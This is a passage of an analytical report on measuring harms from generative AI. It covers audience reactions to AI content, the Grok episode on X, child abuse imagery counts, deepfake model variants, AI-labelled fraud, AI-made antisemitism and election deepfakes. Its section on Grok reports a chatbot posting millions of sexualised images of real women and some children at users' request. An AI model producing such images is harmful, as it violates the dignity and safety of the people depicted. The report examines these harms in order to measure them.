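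The detector is another reason to doubt the finding. EditLens gave LinkedIn posts from 2012 to March 2022, before ChatGPT, an average AI score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the recent posts, and classified 6.6% of the old posts as AI-generated. It may be partly detecting a polished style that some people have always used. If it also tends to give higher scores to long posts without links, whoever wrote them, then part of the finding is that LinkedIn users respond to long posts without links.

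### Why people can dislike AI work and still reward it

Surveys suggest that the public is unhappy with AI-generated content. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, found that 49% of US consumers, and 57% of younger ones, agreed that generative AI had made the quality of available content worse. The survey had only 307 respondents, so the margin of error on the 49% is nearly six points even if they were a random sample. In a larger survey of 1,539 people in October 2025, Gartner (2026) found that half would rather buy from brands that avoid generative AI in their advertising and other consumer-facing content. These answers show what people think of AI content in general, and people can only judge the AI content they recognise.

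In many experiments, telling people that AI made something lowered their opinion of it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes one in which 565 people saw identical paintings under different labels and rated the ones labelled AI-generated lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

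Not every study finds that readers rate a story lower when it is labeled as AI-written. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read a very short story with a human label, an AI label or no author line, and average ratings did not clearly differ. With about 85 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed a small penalty. People who thought more effort had gone into a story enjoyed it more, even when they believed AI had written it.

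Evidence from social media posts is mixed as well. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies in which engagement fell for AI-labelled content, but *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference on TikTok between labelled and unlabelled AI posts. The TikTok comparison was observational, and creators who disclose their use of AI may differ from those who don't. The same study found that 58% of the AI content in one round of data collection and 41% in another had no label.

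People mostly can't tell AI work from human work when it isn't labelled. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites studies of art and poetry in which an AI label lowered ratings even though participants did little better than chance at identifying the real maker. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people shown unlabelled pictures tended to credit the ones they liked to humans, whoever had made them. A person who does this will go on believing that AI art is bad, because they credit every good AI picture to a human.

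This largely explains why the surveys and the LinkedIn study differ. The LinkedIn study concerned undisclosed AI use, so most readers probably didn't know how the posts they reacted to had been written. People can also comment on a post they don't think much of, particularly if the author has promised to send something to everyone who comments. Gartner asked about content as a whole, while the LinkedIn study compared single posts. Even if every author gains a few reactions by posting longer updates more often, readers may find the feed more tiring.

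Suspicion can spread to human work too. In an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people, participants trusted hosts less when their profiles supposedly came from AI, but only if participants believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. As this mix becomes normal online, human writers may lose some trust when readers mistake their work for AI's.

### A direct test, and what remains unmeasured

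*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing how AI affects an audience. The researchers put 680 Americans into groups of five on a discussion site built for the study. Each group spent up to ten minutes on each of three topics: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, while others had a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts or AI-written conversation starters.

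All four tools made comments longer, with the chatbot raising the average from 19 words to 29. But none improved the discussion for readers. All four led to more "dislike" reactions, and participants in the chatbot and conversation-starter groups found the comments less informative and lower in quality than participants in the groups without AI did.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than the LinkedIn figures, but it doesn't settle whether the text itself was worse. In the chatbot groups, only 13% to 16% of comments directly reused the chatbot's wording, so most of what people read was at least partly other participants' own writing. Participants in the AI groups also suspected 38% to 44% of the others of using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without it. The low ratings could reflect duller comments, greater suspicion or both.

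The experiment also differed greatly from a platform flooded with low-quality AI content. Participants wrote for four other people, nobody earned money from views, and no recommendation system chose what they read. Møller and colleagues capped each discussion at ten minutes, so they could not see whether people would have left a worse one. The other evidence does not measure extra search time, which is central to the Florida model. The LinkedIn study counted reactions and comments, and Gartner asked for opinions.

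A platform could measure how bulk AI content affects users by randomly giving some of them a feed with less of it, then comparing them with other users on how long they take to find something they like, how satisfied they are and whether they return the next week. Total time on the app would be a poor substitute. People may spend longer in a feed because they are enjoying it, or because they are still looking for something worth watching.

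## Counting sexual images of real people and children

A fake sexual image can badly hurt the person in it even if only a dozen classmates ever see it, so judging the harm these images do means counting victims as well as images. Most published figures are counts of images or reports, and some of the largest come from a single episode.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. When users ask Grok's X account for a picture, it posts the result publicly. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. Many used it to edit photos of women, and some children, to show them in bikinis or less clothing.

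Demand for Grok images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds over the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January (8 January in the Times's account). On 14 January it stopped everyone from using Grok's X account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked these altered photographs worldwide but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website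 still let users make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described the problem as unsolved.

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had failed in its legal duties over intimate images, child sexual abuse material and children's access to pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. It was still publishing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026).

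### How many of the images were sexualised

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's definition: a photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.

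Conger and colleagues examined 525,000 images posted between 1 and 7 January. The reporters used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify each image as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the 4.4 million images were sexualised depictions of women.

The estimates of 3 million and 1.8 million differ mostly because of whom they include. The CCDH included men and children, and according to The Independent, almost 2 million of its 3 million images showed women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports a smaller count, in which 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images contained people in minimal attire and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages gives 43%, which falls between the shares from the two larger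 counts.

| Count | Images examined | What qualified | Share of all images | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexual pose or situation, revealing clothing or sexual fluids | 65% | Up to 43% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Women in images that a model judged sexual | Women only | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | About 43% |

This agreement makes the numbers hard to dismiss, but it is mostly about what people are wearing in the images. The CCDH's definition includes images that look like ordinary beach photographs. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that Grok typically refused to produce nudity, so much of the total was probably milder than the word "deepfake" suggests. Conger and colleagues compare the episode with Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.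 Grok's output was far larger, but a picture of someone in a bikini is not equivalent to a pornographic video.

Neither estimate could establish that the images were non-consensual. The CCDH did not analyse the prompts or the original photographs, so it says it couldn't tell whether an image was an edited photograph or a new creation, whether the original was already sexualised or whether the person had agreed. The Times's models also classified only the finished pictures. Some users may have asked for invented women or, like Musk, for pictures of themselves. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, nevertheless calls all 3 million images non-consensual.

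In individual cases the lack of consent is clear. One woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". AI Forensics also read the users' requests. In most of the examples it found involving minors, a teenager, usually a girl, asked Grok for an innocent picture of herself, and men then replied with their own prompts to Grok.

Researchers could estimate the non-consensual share by sampling requests at random and checking whether the person asking was the person pictured, but they would need better access to X's data than they have had. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused a 2025 data request from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that was trying to track promotion of "nudify" tools on large platforms.

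### The estimate for children

The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted ones, which gives the published estimate of 23,338. Another random sample of the same size would have contained a slightly different number. For a rare item, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, which here is about 10. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, giving 81 to 121 images in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. For the 3 million total, chance alone could shift the estimate by only about 1% either way.

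Mistakes about age could affect the estimate more than chance. If the software wrongly classed one in every 1,000 of the other images as a sexualised child, those errors would make up about 20 of the 101. Mistaking children for adults would lower the estimate.

AI Forensics found a much lower rate. It used Google's Gemini model to find people who looked 18 or younger, who appeared in 2% of its images. Its staff then reviewed those images by hand and found 30 showing young women or girls in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 like these, well below the CCDH's range. AI Forensics published on 5 January, before the episode ended, so the true rate may have differed between the two samples. Differences in how the groups defined these images and judged age could also explain the gap. It is safe to say there were thousands of such images, but the figure of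 23,000 is less exact than it looks.

Engadget reports that 29% of the child images in the CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that images from deleted posts remained available through direct links.

### What a hotline finds

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts only images and videos that its analysts have assessed and found criminal under British law. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, 14% more than the year before. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

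The remaining 4,586 items were still images. The 2025 total of 8,029 was a record, and the 14% rise implies about 7,000 items in 2024. Nearly all of those were stills, so the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025. It then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 still images as criminal in the first half of 2026.

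Pandey's 40% increase compares six months with the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate of discovery nearly tripled. Compared with 2024, it rose by about 80%. The 40% is also based on a 2025 total of 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data. The half-year figures leave out videos, so they can't show whether the surge in AI video continued.

Offenders probably did not make a third fewer still images in 2025. Some may have switched to video, but hotline counts also fluctuate because the material comes in clusters. The Japan Times reported that the IWF found AI material on 210 webpages in the first half of 2025, with 1,286 videos on them, or about six per page. Finding one large collection in December instead of January can change a year's total. The size of the increase also depends on what is counted. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* covers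 the same year in which the total number of images and videos rose by 14%.

A hotline total is best read as a minimum, because analysts can't see images in private chats or on home computers, and they find more when they search harder or receive better tips. The count is still firmer evidence than a software estimate, since analysts looked at the counted items and found them illegal.

Analysts may also fail to recognise AI images they see. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts used to recognise many by their polished, airbrushed look, but in 2025 they also found grainy, badly lit ones that resembled ordinary photographs. AI accounted for 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded that year, but the true share is probably somewhat higher, because unrecognised AI images would be counted as conventional ones.

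That 1% is evidence against claims that AI now dominates child abuse imagery, though it covers only still images. The IWF placed 65% of AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. It concludes that offenders are using AI to create more violent material. The figures fit that conclusion, but analysts may find AI videos in different places from other videos, which could skew the comparison.

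Girls appeared in 97% of the AI stills in 2025, and 44% of the stills showed children who looked between seven and ten. The IWF warns that these percentages don't describe individual children, since an offender may make a large set of images of one child. Analysts often see new AI images of children whose past abuse is already well known to them. Calling such an image "synthetic" can hide that it has a real victim.

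### What American tip-offs contain

Amazon's scans of its training data produced most of NCMEC's AI-labelled reports for 2025, but Amazon's reports gave police nothing to act on. A company spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that its safeguards couldn't provide the same detail as consumer-facing tools. The article also notes that Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

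NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the rest.

| Reports in 2025, leaving out Amazon's AI division | At least |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse files with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to show how | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
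| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

These categories add up to 330,000. Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the 1.5 million total leaves 400,000, and rounding could explain much of the difference. Both figures are less than 2% of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025.

Leaving out Amazon also shrinks the 22-fold rise in the headline total between 2024 and 2025. Pfefferkorn found that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, though it isn't clear how many carried the AI label. AI-labeled reports from everyone else grew about five- or six-fold if none did, and nine- to eleven-fold if all did. Either rise is steep, but some of it may reflect companies scanning more uploads or using the label more often.

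A report also doesn't show that a tool produced anything. The 30,000 attempts may include many that the tool refused, and a company with good safeguards could file more reports than one that doesn't look for such attempts. Reports don't always help children, either. More than half of those from Amazon's AI division and from xAI lacked enough information for NCMEC to identify the offence's jurisdiction. NCMEC says both companies' reports improved in early 2026.

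### Models of particular people

None of these counts include private use of open-weight models, but some of the model variants are public. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used listing data up to December 2024 from the model-sharing site Civitai and found a total of 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged as depicting a celebrity. These variants had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022.

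They also hand-labelled 15,349 variants from two popular families of image models, using names and descriptions on Civitai and another large repository. About 2,080 variants depicted identifiable people, and 96% of these were of women. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity variants, 97 were of women, mostly actresses and musicians. Not everyone depicted was famous. Uploaders had tagged more than 1,000 variants with Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

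The supply was concentrated too. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

Downloads are a poor measure of abuse because someone might download ten variants and never use them, or use one to make thousands of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer sexual purpose from the listings. About 15% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy", but well under 1% had an explicit tag. In the hand-labelled group, 12% of the variants depicting real people also counted as sexual, usually because the person worked in adult films.

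The true share intended for sexual images is probably higher, because Civitai bans suggestive depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason not to state that purpose. Some users may just want fan art or parody, but the listings don't show which ones. The finding about women is much more reliable, since it depends on whose likeness the variant reproduces, not on its intended use.

### Victims

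To measure victimisation, a survey must include questions about respondents' own images. The two surveys covered earlier did, and the estimated share of victims was 2.2% of people across ten countries and, in some countries, as many as one child in 25.

Other survey questions produce larger numbers that are easy to misread. Hawkins and colleagues cite research in which 15% of US high-school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" a sexually explicit deepfake. In a school of 1,000 pupils, one well-known deepfake of one person could lead all 1,000 to answer yes to the American question. "Experienced" could cover receiving or seeing a deepfake as well as appearing in one. These figures are a rough guide to how many teenagers know that this happens to people like them, which may cause fear, but they are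 not rates of victimisation.

Some children seek help through Report Remove, a British service where under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Reports in which analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material rose from 221 to 268.

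The monthly rate has roughly doubled, but children judge for themselves whether an image is "fake", and the label includes pictures edited without AI. Children could mark an image as fake only from 2025, so some of the growth may come from more of them using the option. The total is also far below the survey estimates. To make a report, a child has to know about the service and be willing to tell a stranger what happened, and many may prefer that no adult find out.

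Much of the evidence about effects on victims comes from organizations that help them. The charity NSPCC says that children who contact its Childline service about such images are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn. NCMEC describes bullying by classmates, and extortion cases in which a child followed the standard advice and refused to send a nude picture, but the offender faked one to use as blackmail. In many cases where NCMEC knows the victim's identity, the offender was someone in the child's life.

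These accounts are good evidence that serious harm occurs, but they can't show how severe or lasting it is for the average victim, because children who cope well, or who never learn that an image exists, have less reason to call. An IWF analyst says that victims feel AI imagery "just as keenly" as traditional abuse imagery, but this is a professional's judgement, not a measurement. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow victims and similar classmates over time, comparing outcomes such as school attendance and mental health. They would also have to separate the effect of the image from that of the bullying around it, which may have started first.

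### Videos that moderators let through

Some sexualised AI material shows no real person who could complain. *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches* (Harrison Dupré, November 2026) described many Facebook accounts devoted to nearly photorealistic videos of older male coaches touching young female gymnasts and dancers, some of whom look like teenagers. The touching ranges from unnecessary to obviously abusive, and the athletes often smile or giggle as though it were normal.

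Users reported the videos, but Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that they did not break its rules. It reversed that decision after the reporter followed up. The rules had not stopped the material from spreading, and users' reports had not worked either.

Critics say the videos normalise abuse. That is plausible, because a young gymnast who thinks such touching is ordinary has less reason to tell anyone. The article doesn't measure any such effect, and it would be hard to isolate, since abuse in these sports long predates AI.

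If the athletes are invented, no victim will contact Report Remove or mention the videos in a survey. A company that considers a video acceptable also has little reason to report it to NCMEC. Until the reporter intervened, Meta's moderation records presumably listed the users' complaints as reports of harmless content.

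## Assessing fraud, hate and political deception

People lose money to a fake investment advert only if they see it and believe it. Assessing deceptive material therefore requires measuring separately how many items exist, how many people saw them, and what those people believed or did as a result. Hateful material requires the same measurements, though it may frighten the people it attacks without deceiving anyone.

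Scam attempts and losses can grow at very different rates. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, says it recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions. The report itself, the British banking industry's yearly count, shows that cases in which a fraudster tricked a customer into making a payment rose by only 7%, and losses from them rose by 19% to £576 million. The two sets of data cover different banks, but attempts evidently grew much faster than successes.

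### How a fraud gets an AI label

The most detailed official figures on AI and fraud come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. These make up about 2% of the million complaints IC3 received and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so these figures can't show a trend.

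A complaint gets the label if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That could include a complaint from someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading bot", even if the scammers wrote every message themselves, or from someone who only guessed that a voice was cloned. When AI did play a part, the total includes the whole loss, even if it supplied only a profile picture. But a victim who never suspected that a chatbot wrote the messages has no reason to mention AI.

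The FBI believes AI-enabled fraud is heavily undercounted. It points out that victims lost $632 million to investment scams labelled as involving AI, out of over $8 billion lost to all investment scams, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be right, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scammers used little AI.

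| Crime type | AI-labelled losses | Share of all losses of this type | Average AI-labelled loss | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632m | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | $30m | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Tech support | $19m | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence | $19m | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Government impersonation | $7m | 0.9% | $27,000 | $25,000 |

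The shares and averages in the table are calculated from the FBI's totals. The agency's breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the AI-labelled complaints and $799 million of the losses.

The average AI-labelled complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference probably comes from the mix of crimes rather than from AI making scams more lucrative, because investment scams are the costliest common type and make up a much larger share of the AI-labelled complaints. Within investment scams, the average AI-labelled loss is only about a fifth higher than the overall average, and in tech-support and romance scams it is lower.

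The high average for business email compromise, in which a scammer typically poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money, is based on just 135 complaints. A single theft like the $25 million video-call case would have nearly doubled that year's total.

The FBI's data show little sign that AI scams affect older people especially badly, although this is a common worry. People aged 60 and over reported 39% of losses labelled as AI-related and 37% of all losses.

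Many victims never report fraud. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, received reports of just over $12 billion in fraud losses for 2024 and estimates that the true losses could have been as high as $195.9 billion. That upper estimate is about 16 times the reported figure, but multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 16 would be a mistake, because nobody knows whether victims of AI-assisted fraud are more or less likely than others to report it.

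### British figures and the voice-cloning test

The City of London Police, who lead on fraud for the UK, use a narrower measure: reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor. These rose from 193 in the 2024–25 financial year to 956 in 2025–26, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The fivefold rise in reports may not reflect an equal rise in AI fraud, because news coverage of deepfakes may have made victims more likely to suspect AI, and a new reporting service replaced the old one in December 2025.

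The AI-labelled losses are small compared with the £879.8 million of investment fraud losses reported in the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). Even if all of them came from investment fraud, AI would account for only about 1% of that total, compared with 7% in the FBI's data. The gap may partly reflect a real difference between Britain and America, but a label applied to any mention of AI will also catch more cases than one that requires the victim to blame AI.

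The total used for comparison is also uncertain. UK Finance puts investment scams at £221.5 million for the same year, a quarter of the police figure. Its members count payments they have confirmed as fraudulent, while the police count what victims report.

UK Finance's breakdown allows a rough test of the fear that cloned voices would greatly increase impersonation fraud. Losses to "CEO fraud", where scammers pose as a company's boss, fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021. Losses to scammers posing as bank staff or police officers fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since at least 2020. In the FBI's data, distress scams, where a caller may clone the voice of a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million of AI-labelled losses.

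The fall in impersonation losses is evidence against a wave of voice-cloning fraud, but it doesn't show that cloning had no effect. British banks now check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, and they show warnings during the payment, so a scam can fail even after a voice clone has fooled the customer. Losses might have fallen further without AI.

Losses from investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams each reached a record, and together they rose by 35% to £437 million. The name check does little to prevent these scams because the customer intends to pay the criminal's account. The scams can also run for years before the victim notices, so part of the 2025 total comes from frauds that began earlier.

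### Creators whose faces sell the scam

Many AI-labelled frauds harm the public figures they impersonate as well as the people who lose money. The City of London Police found that investment fraud made up the largest share of AI-related reports, and that victims had commonly seen AI-generated videos of trusted public figures recommending the investment. In one case, someone invested after seeing what looked like a well-known celebrity on social media, then saw fake profits and came under pressure to invest more.

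Online creators are obvious targets for impersonation because their followers trust them and hours of their face and voice are public. Michelle (2026), in *AI Is Put On Blast For Stealing Creators' Faces, Businesses Could Suffer*, describes concerns about lost income, damaged reputations and weak protection. A follower who loses savings to a fake may blame the creator, and a sponsor may prefer someone whose name isn't attached to a scam.

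Fraud statistics are a poor measure of the harm to creators who are impersonated. The FBI records the loss of whoever files the complaint, which in these cases is usually the follower. Creators might file under identity theft, with 460 AI-labelled complaints, or intellectual property and counterfeiting, with 63, but neither category separates creators from anyone else. A better measure would start with a sample of creators and search for fake accounts and adverts using their likeness, then record how many people saw each one, how long it stayed up and how much sponsorship and time the creator lost.

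Platforms can earn money from political deception. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites New York Times reporting that Meta ran more than 150,000 political advertising scams involving deepfakes and misleading paid content, and earned over $49 million from them in seven years. Some of those adverts must predate today's AI tools, so the figures don't measure AI fraud alone, but they do show that scammers will pay for distribution, at an average of about $330 an advert.

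### One study of AI-generated hate

*AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), by CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, covers 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. Staff found the posts with keyword searches, AI-powered detection tools and manual review. Trained analysts then judged whether each was antisemitic and whether AI had made it, using platform labels, watermarks, captions and visible signs of synthesis.

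This is a collection of examples, so it can't show how common AI-made hate is. The analysts would have missed realistic fakes that carried no label or watermark, and nearly all the posts are in English. CyberWell's *The Evolution of Online Antisemitism* reports that its software flagged 185,229 posts as probably antisemitic in the 11 months after the Hamas attacks of October 2023, but the 307 can't be expressed as a share of that total because the flags were unreviewed and came from an earlier period.

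*A Home for Hate* used a method better suited to estimating volume. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify posts, and the model marked 679,584 as antisemitic. Its published F1 score was 0.85, which combines the share of flagged posts that were antisemitic with the share of antisemitic posts that the model caught. If both shares were 85%, about 100,000 of the flagged posts would not be antisemitic, but the model would have missed about as many that were, so the total would still be roughly right. Estimating the volume of AI-made hate would take a similar classifier and a second check, with its own error rates, for whether AI made each post.

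CyberWell's data are more useful for measuring reach. The 307 posts drew more than 30 million views, or about 99,000 each. One Instagram user, who made fake news segments containing antisemitic stories, accounted for 5.5% of the posts and 18.6% of the views. This user's posts averaged about 330,000 views, compared with 85,000 for the other posts. These averages cover only the posts CyberWell found, and widely shared posts are easier to find.

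CyberWell saw a sharp increase in AI-made antisemitic posts in June 2025, during the 12 days of fighting between Israel and Iran, when one creator's AI-generated song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv spread across all the major platforms. Copies of the song account for a significant share of the 307 posts. CyberWell found that calls for or justifications of violence are more than twice as common in AI-made antisemitic posts as in posts made by users without AI, but the song could explain a good part of that difference.

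Platforms had removed 63.5% of the AI posts, compared with 52.5% of the posts in CyberWell's 2025 dataset of online antisemitism. X, which removes little, supplied 37% of the 2025 dataset but only 8% of the AI posts. Without X, the rates are about 67% and 66%, so there is little sign that platforms treat AI-made hate more strictly. Many violent posts reached large audiences before platforms removed them. CyberWell also reports posts to Meta, TikTok and YouTube as a trusted partner, so its examples may be removed more often than similar posts it never found.

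The study does not measure how seeing the posts affected people. Most of the posts repeated old stereotypes, such as Jews being greedy, and a viewer who laughs at one may already have believed it. A Jewish teenager who sees the song in a feed may be frightened without being deceived. Measuring effects on belief or fear would require asking people, ideally after randomly varying what they saw.

### From the "first AI election" to the 2026 midterms

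According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 US presidential contest was expected to be the "first AI election", and experts feared that fake videos and invented proof of ballot-rigging would overwhelm the public. Press reports identified many attempts to sway opinion, but *The Deepfakes We Missed* found that successful deepfake videos of public figures made up little of the observed harm.

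AI-generated pictures of a displaced girl clutching a puppy after Hurricane Helene were among the best-known political images of that autumn. Opponents of President Biden cited them as evidence that the government had mishandled the disaster. Live Science's *AI slop is on the rise* notes that even a recognisable fake can mislead people who only glance at it. It is much harder to tell whether the pictures changed anyone's opinion of Biden, since the people sharing them were already his critics.

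Campaigns themselves used far more AI in 2026. On 6 October, Ridout and Franz, political scientists who help run the Wesleyan Media Project's long-running count of American campaign advertising, published an early total of AI-generated adverts. Their article, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), reports that many of the adverts did not disclose the use of AI. By 16 October the project had counted more than 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Spending had passed $137 million by 19 October, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). The vast majority of the adverts came from Republican campaigns, which showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes.

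The count covers any advert that used AI-generated material, so an obvious cartoon counts the same as a realistic speech that the candidate never gave. Spending is a better guide to exposure than the number of adverts, because most of the money presumably bought airtime. Neither figure can show whether an advert changed anyone's vote, and campaigns raise their spending in October whether or not they use AI. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers could show some voters an AI-made attack advert, others a conventional one with the same message and others neither, then ask them about the candidates again a few weeks later.

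The midterms also brought foreign operations. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the disinformation researcher Darren Linvill, who said the stories were convincing enough that legitimate outlets published them. It isn't known how many people read them.

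### Whether cheaper fakes mean more deception

Sceptics argue that political deception has always been limited more by people's attention than by the difficulty of making false material. Anyone could already type a rumour or put a false caption on a real photograph. People also tend to choose and share claims that suit what they already think. The total effect is roughly the number of false items multiplied by the views per item and the change in belief per view. If AI produces ten times as many false items but people spend no more time on political news, each item gets about a tenth of the views and the total effect barely changes.

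Those who are more worried reply that AI affects the other parts of that sum. A realistic video may convince more of its viewers than a typed rumour would. AI also lets a propagandist cheaply tailor messages to each voter, in any language. And once people know that any video might be fake, they may stop believing genuine ones, which does harm even if fakes get no more views.

The midterm adverts mostly support the sceptics. Campaigns spent roughly $600,000 per AI-made advert, far more than it costs to generate a short clip, so they evidently still had to pay for an audience. The CyberWell data also support the sceptics, since one song and one account had a large effect on what people saw. But AI did change what the adverts could show, because filming an opponent in an invented scene used to require a lookalike or an effects studio.

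The Iranian operation is a better example for people worried about AI-generated deception. Its operatives used AI to write well enough that editors published their stories, which might otherwise have required a staff of fluent writers. However, seven fluent writers could have produced 100 stories in a few weeks without AI, and small outlets reach only small audiences.

Limited attention is a weaker argument for fraud, because a scammer's private message doesn't compete for space in anyone's feed and one success can be worth more than $100,000. Labour is also a real cost for scammers. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI describes them as long psychological manipulations run largely by criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. It also reports that AI lets scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations that look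 different to each target. Cheaper conversations could well lead to more victims. Record British losses to investment and romance scams are consistent with this but don't prove that AI caused the rise.

Doubt about genuine footage is the hardest effect to measure because there is no fake to count. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts fear such doubt after a deepfake appeared in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. Checking a clip with a chatbot may not help. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

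Some experimental evidence supports the fear. On the discussion site that Møller and colleagues built, participants were much more suspicious of one another in the groups with AI tools. Even in the groups without them, some people suspected others of using AI, presumably wrongly. But these participants were judging strangers' comments about cats and oats. Voters may be slower to dismiss a video of a politician they dislike, and quicker to dismiss one of a politician they support.

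## Measuring what creators gain in output and quality

A creator who works faster with AI can use the saved time to make more work, improve each piece or do something else. A study that only counts finished pieces or only rates their quality can therefore miss part of the gain. Most experiments on creators use tasks that take less than an hour. Records from art-sharing sites cover years of real work, but the artists chose whether to use AI.

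### Story ideas from a chatbot

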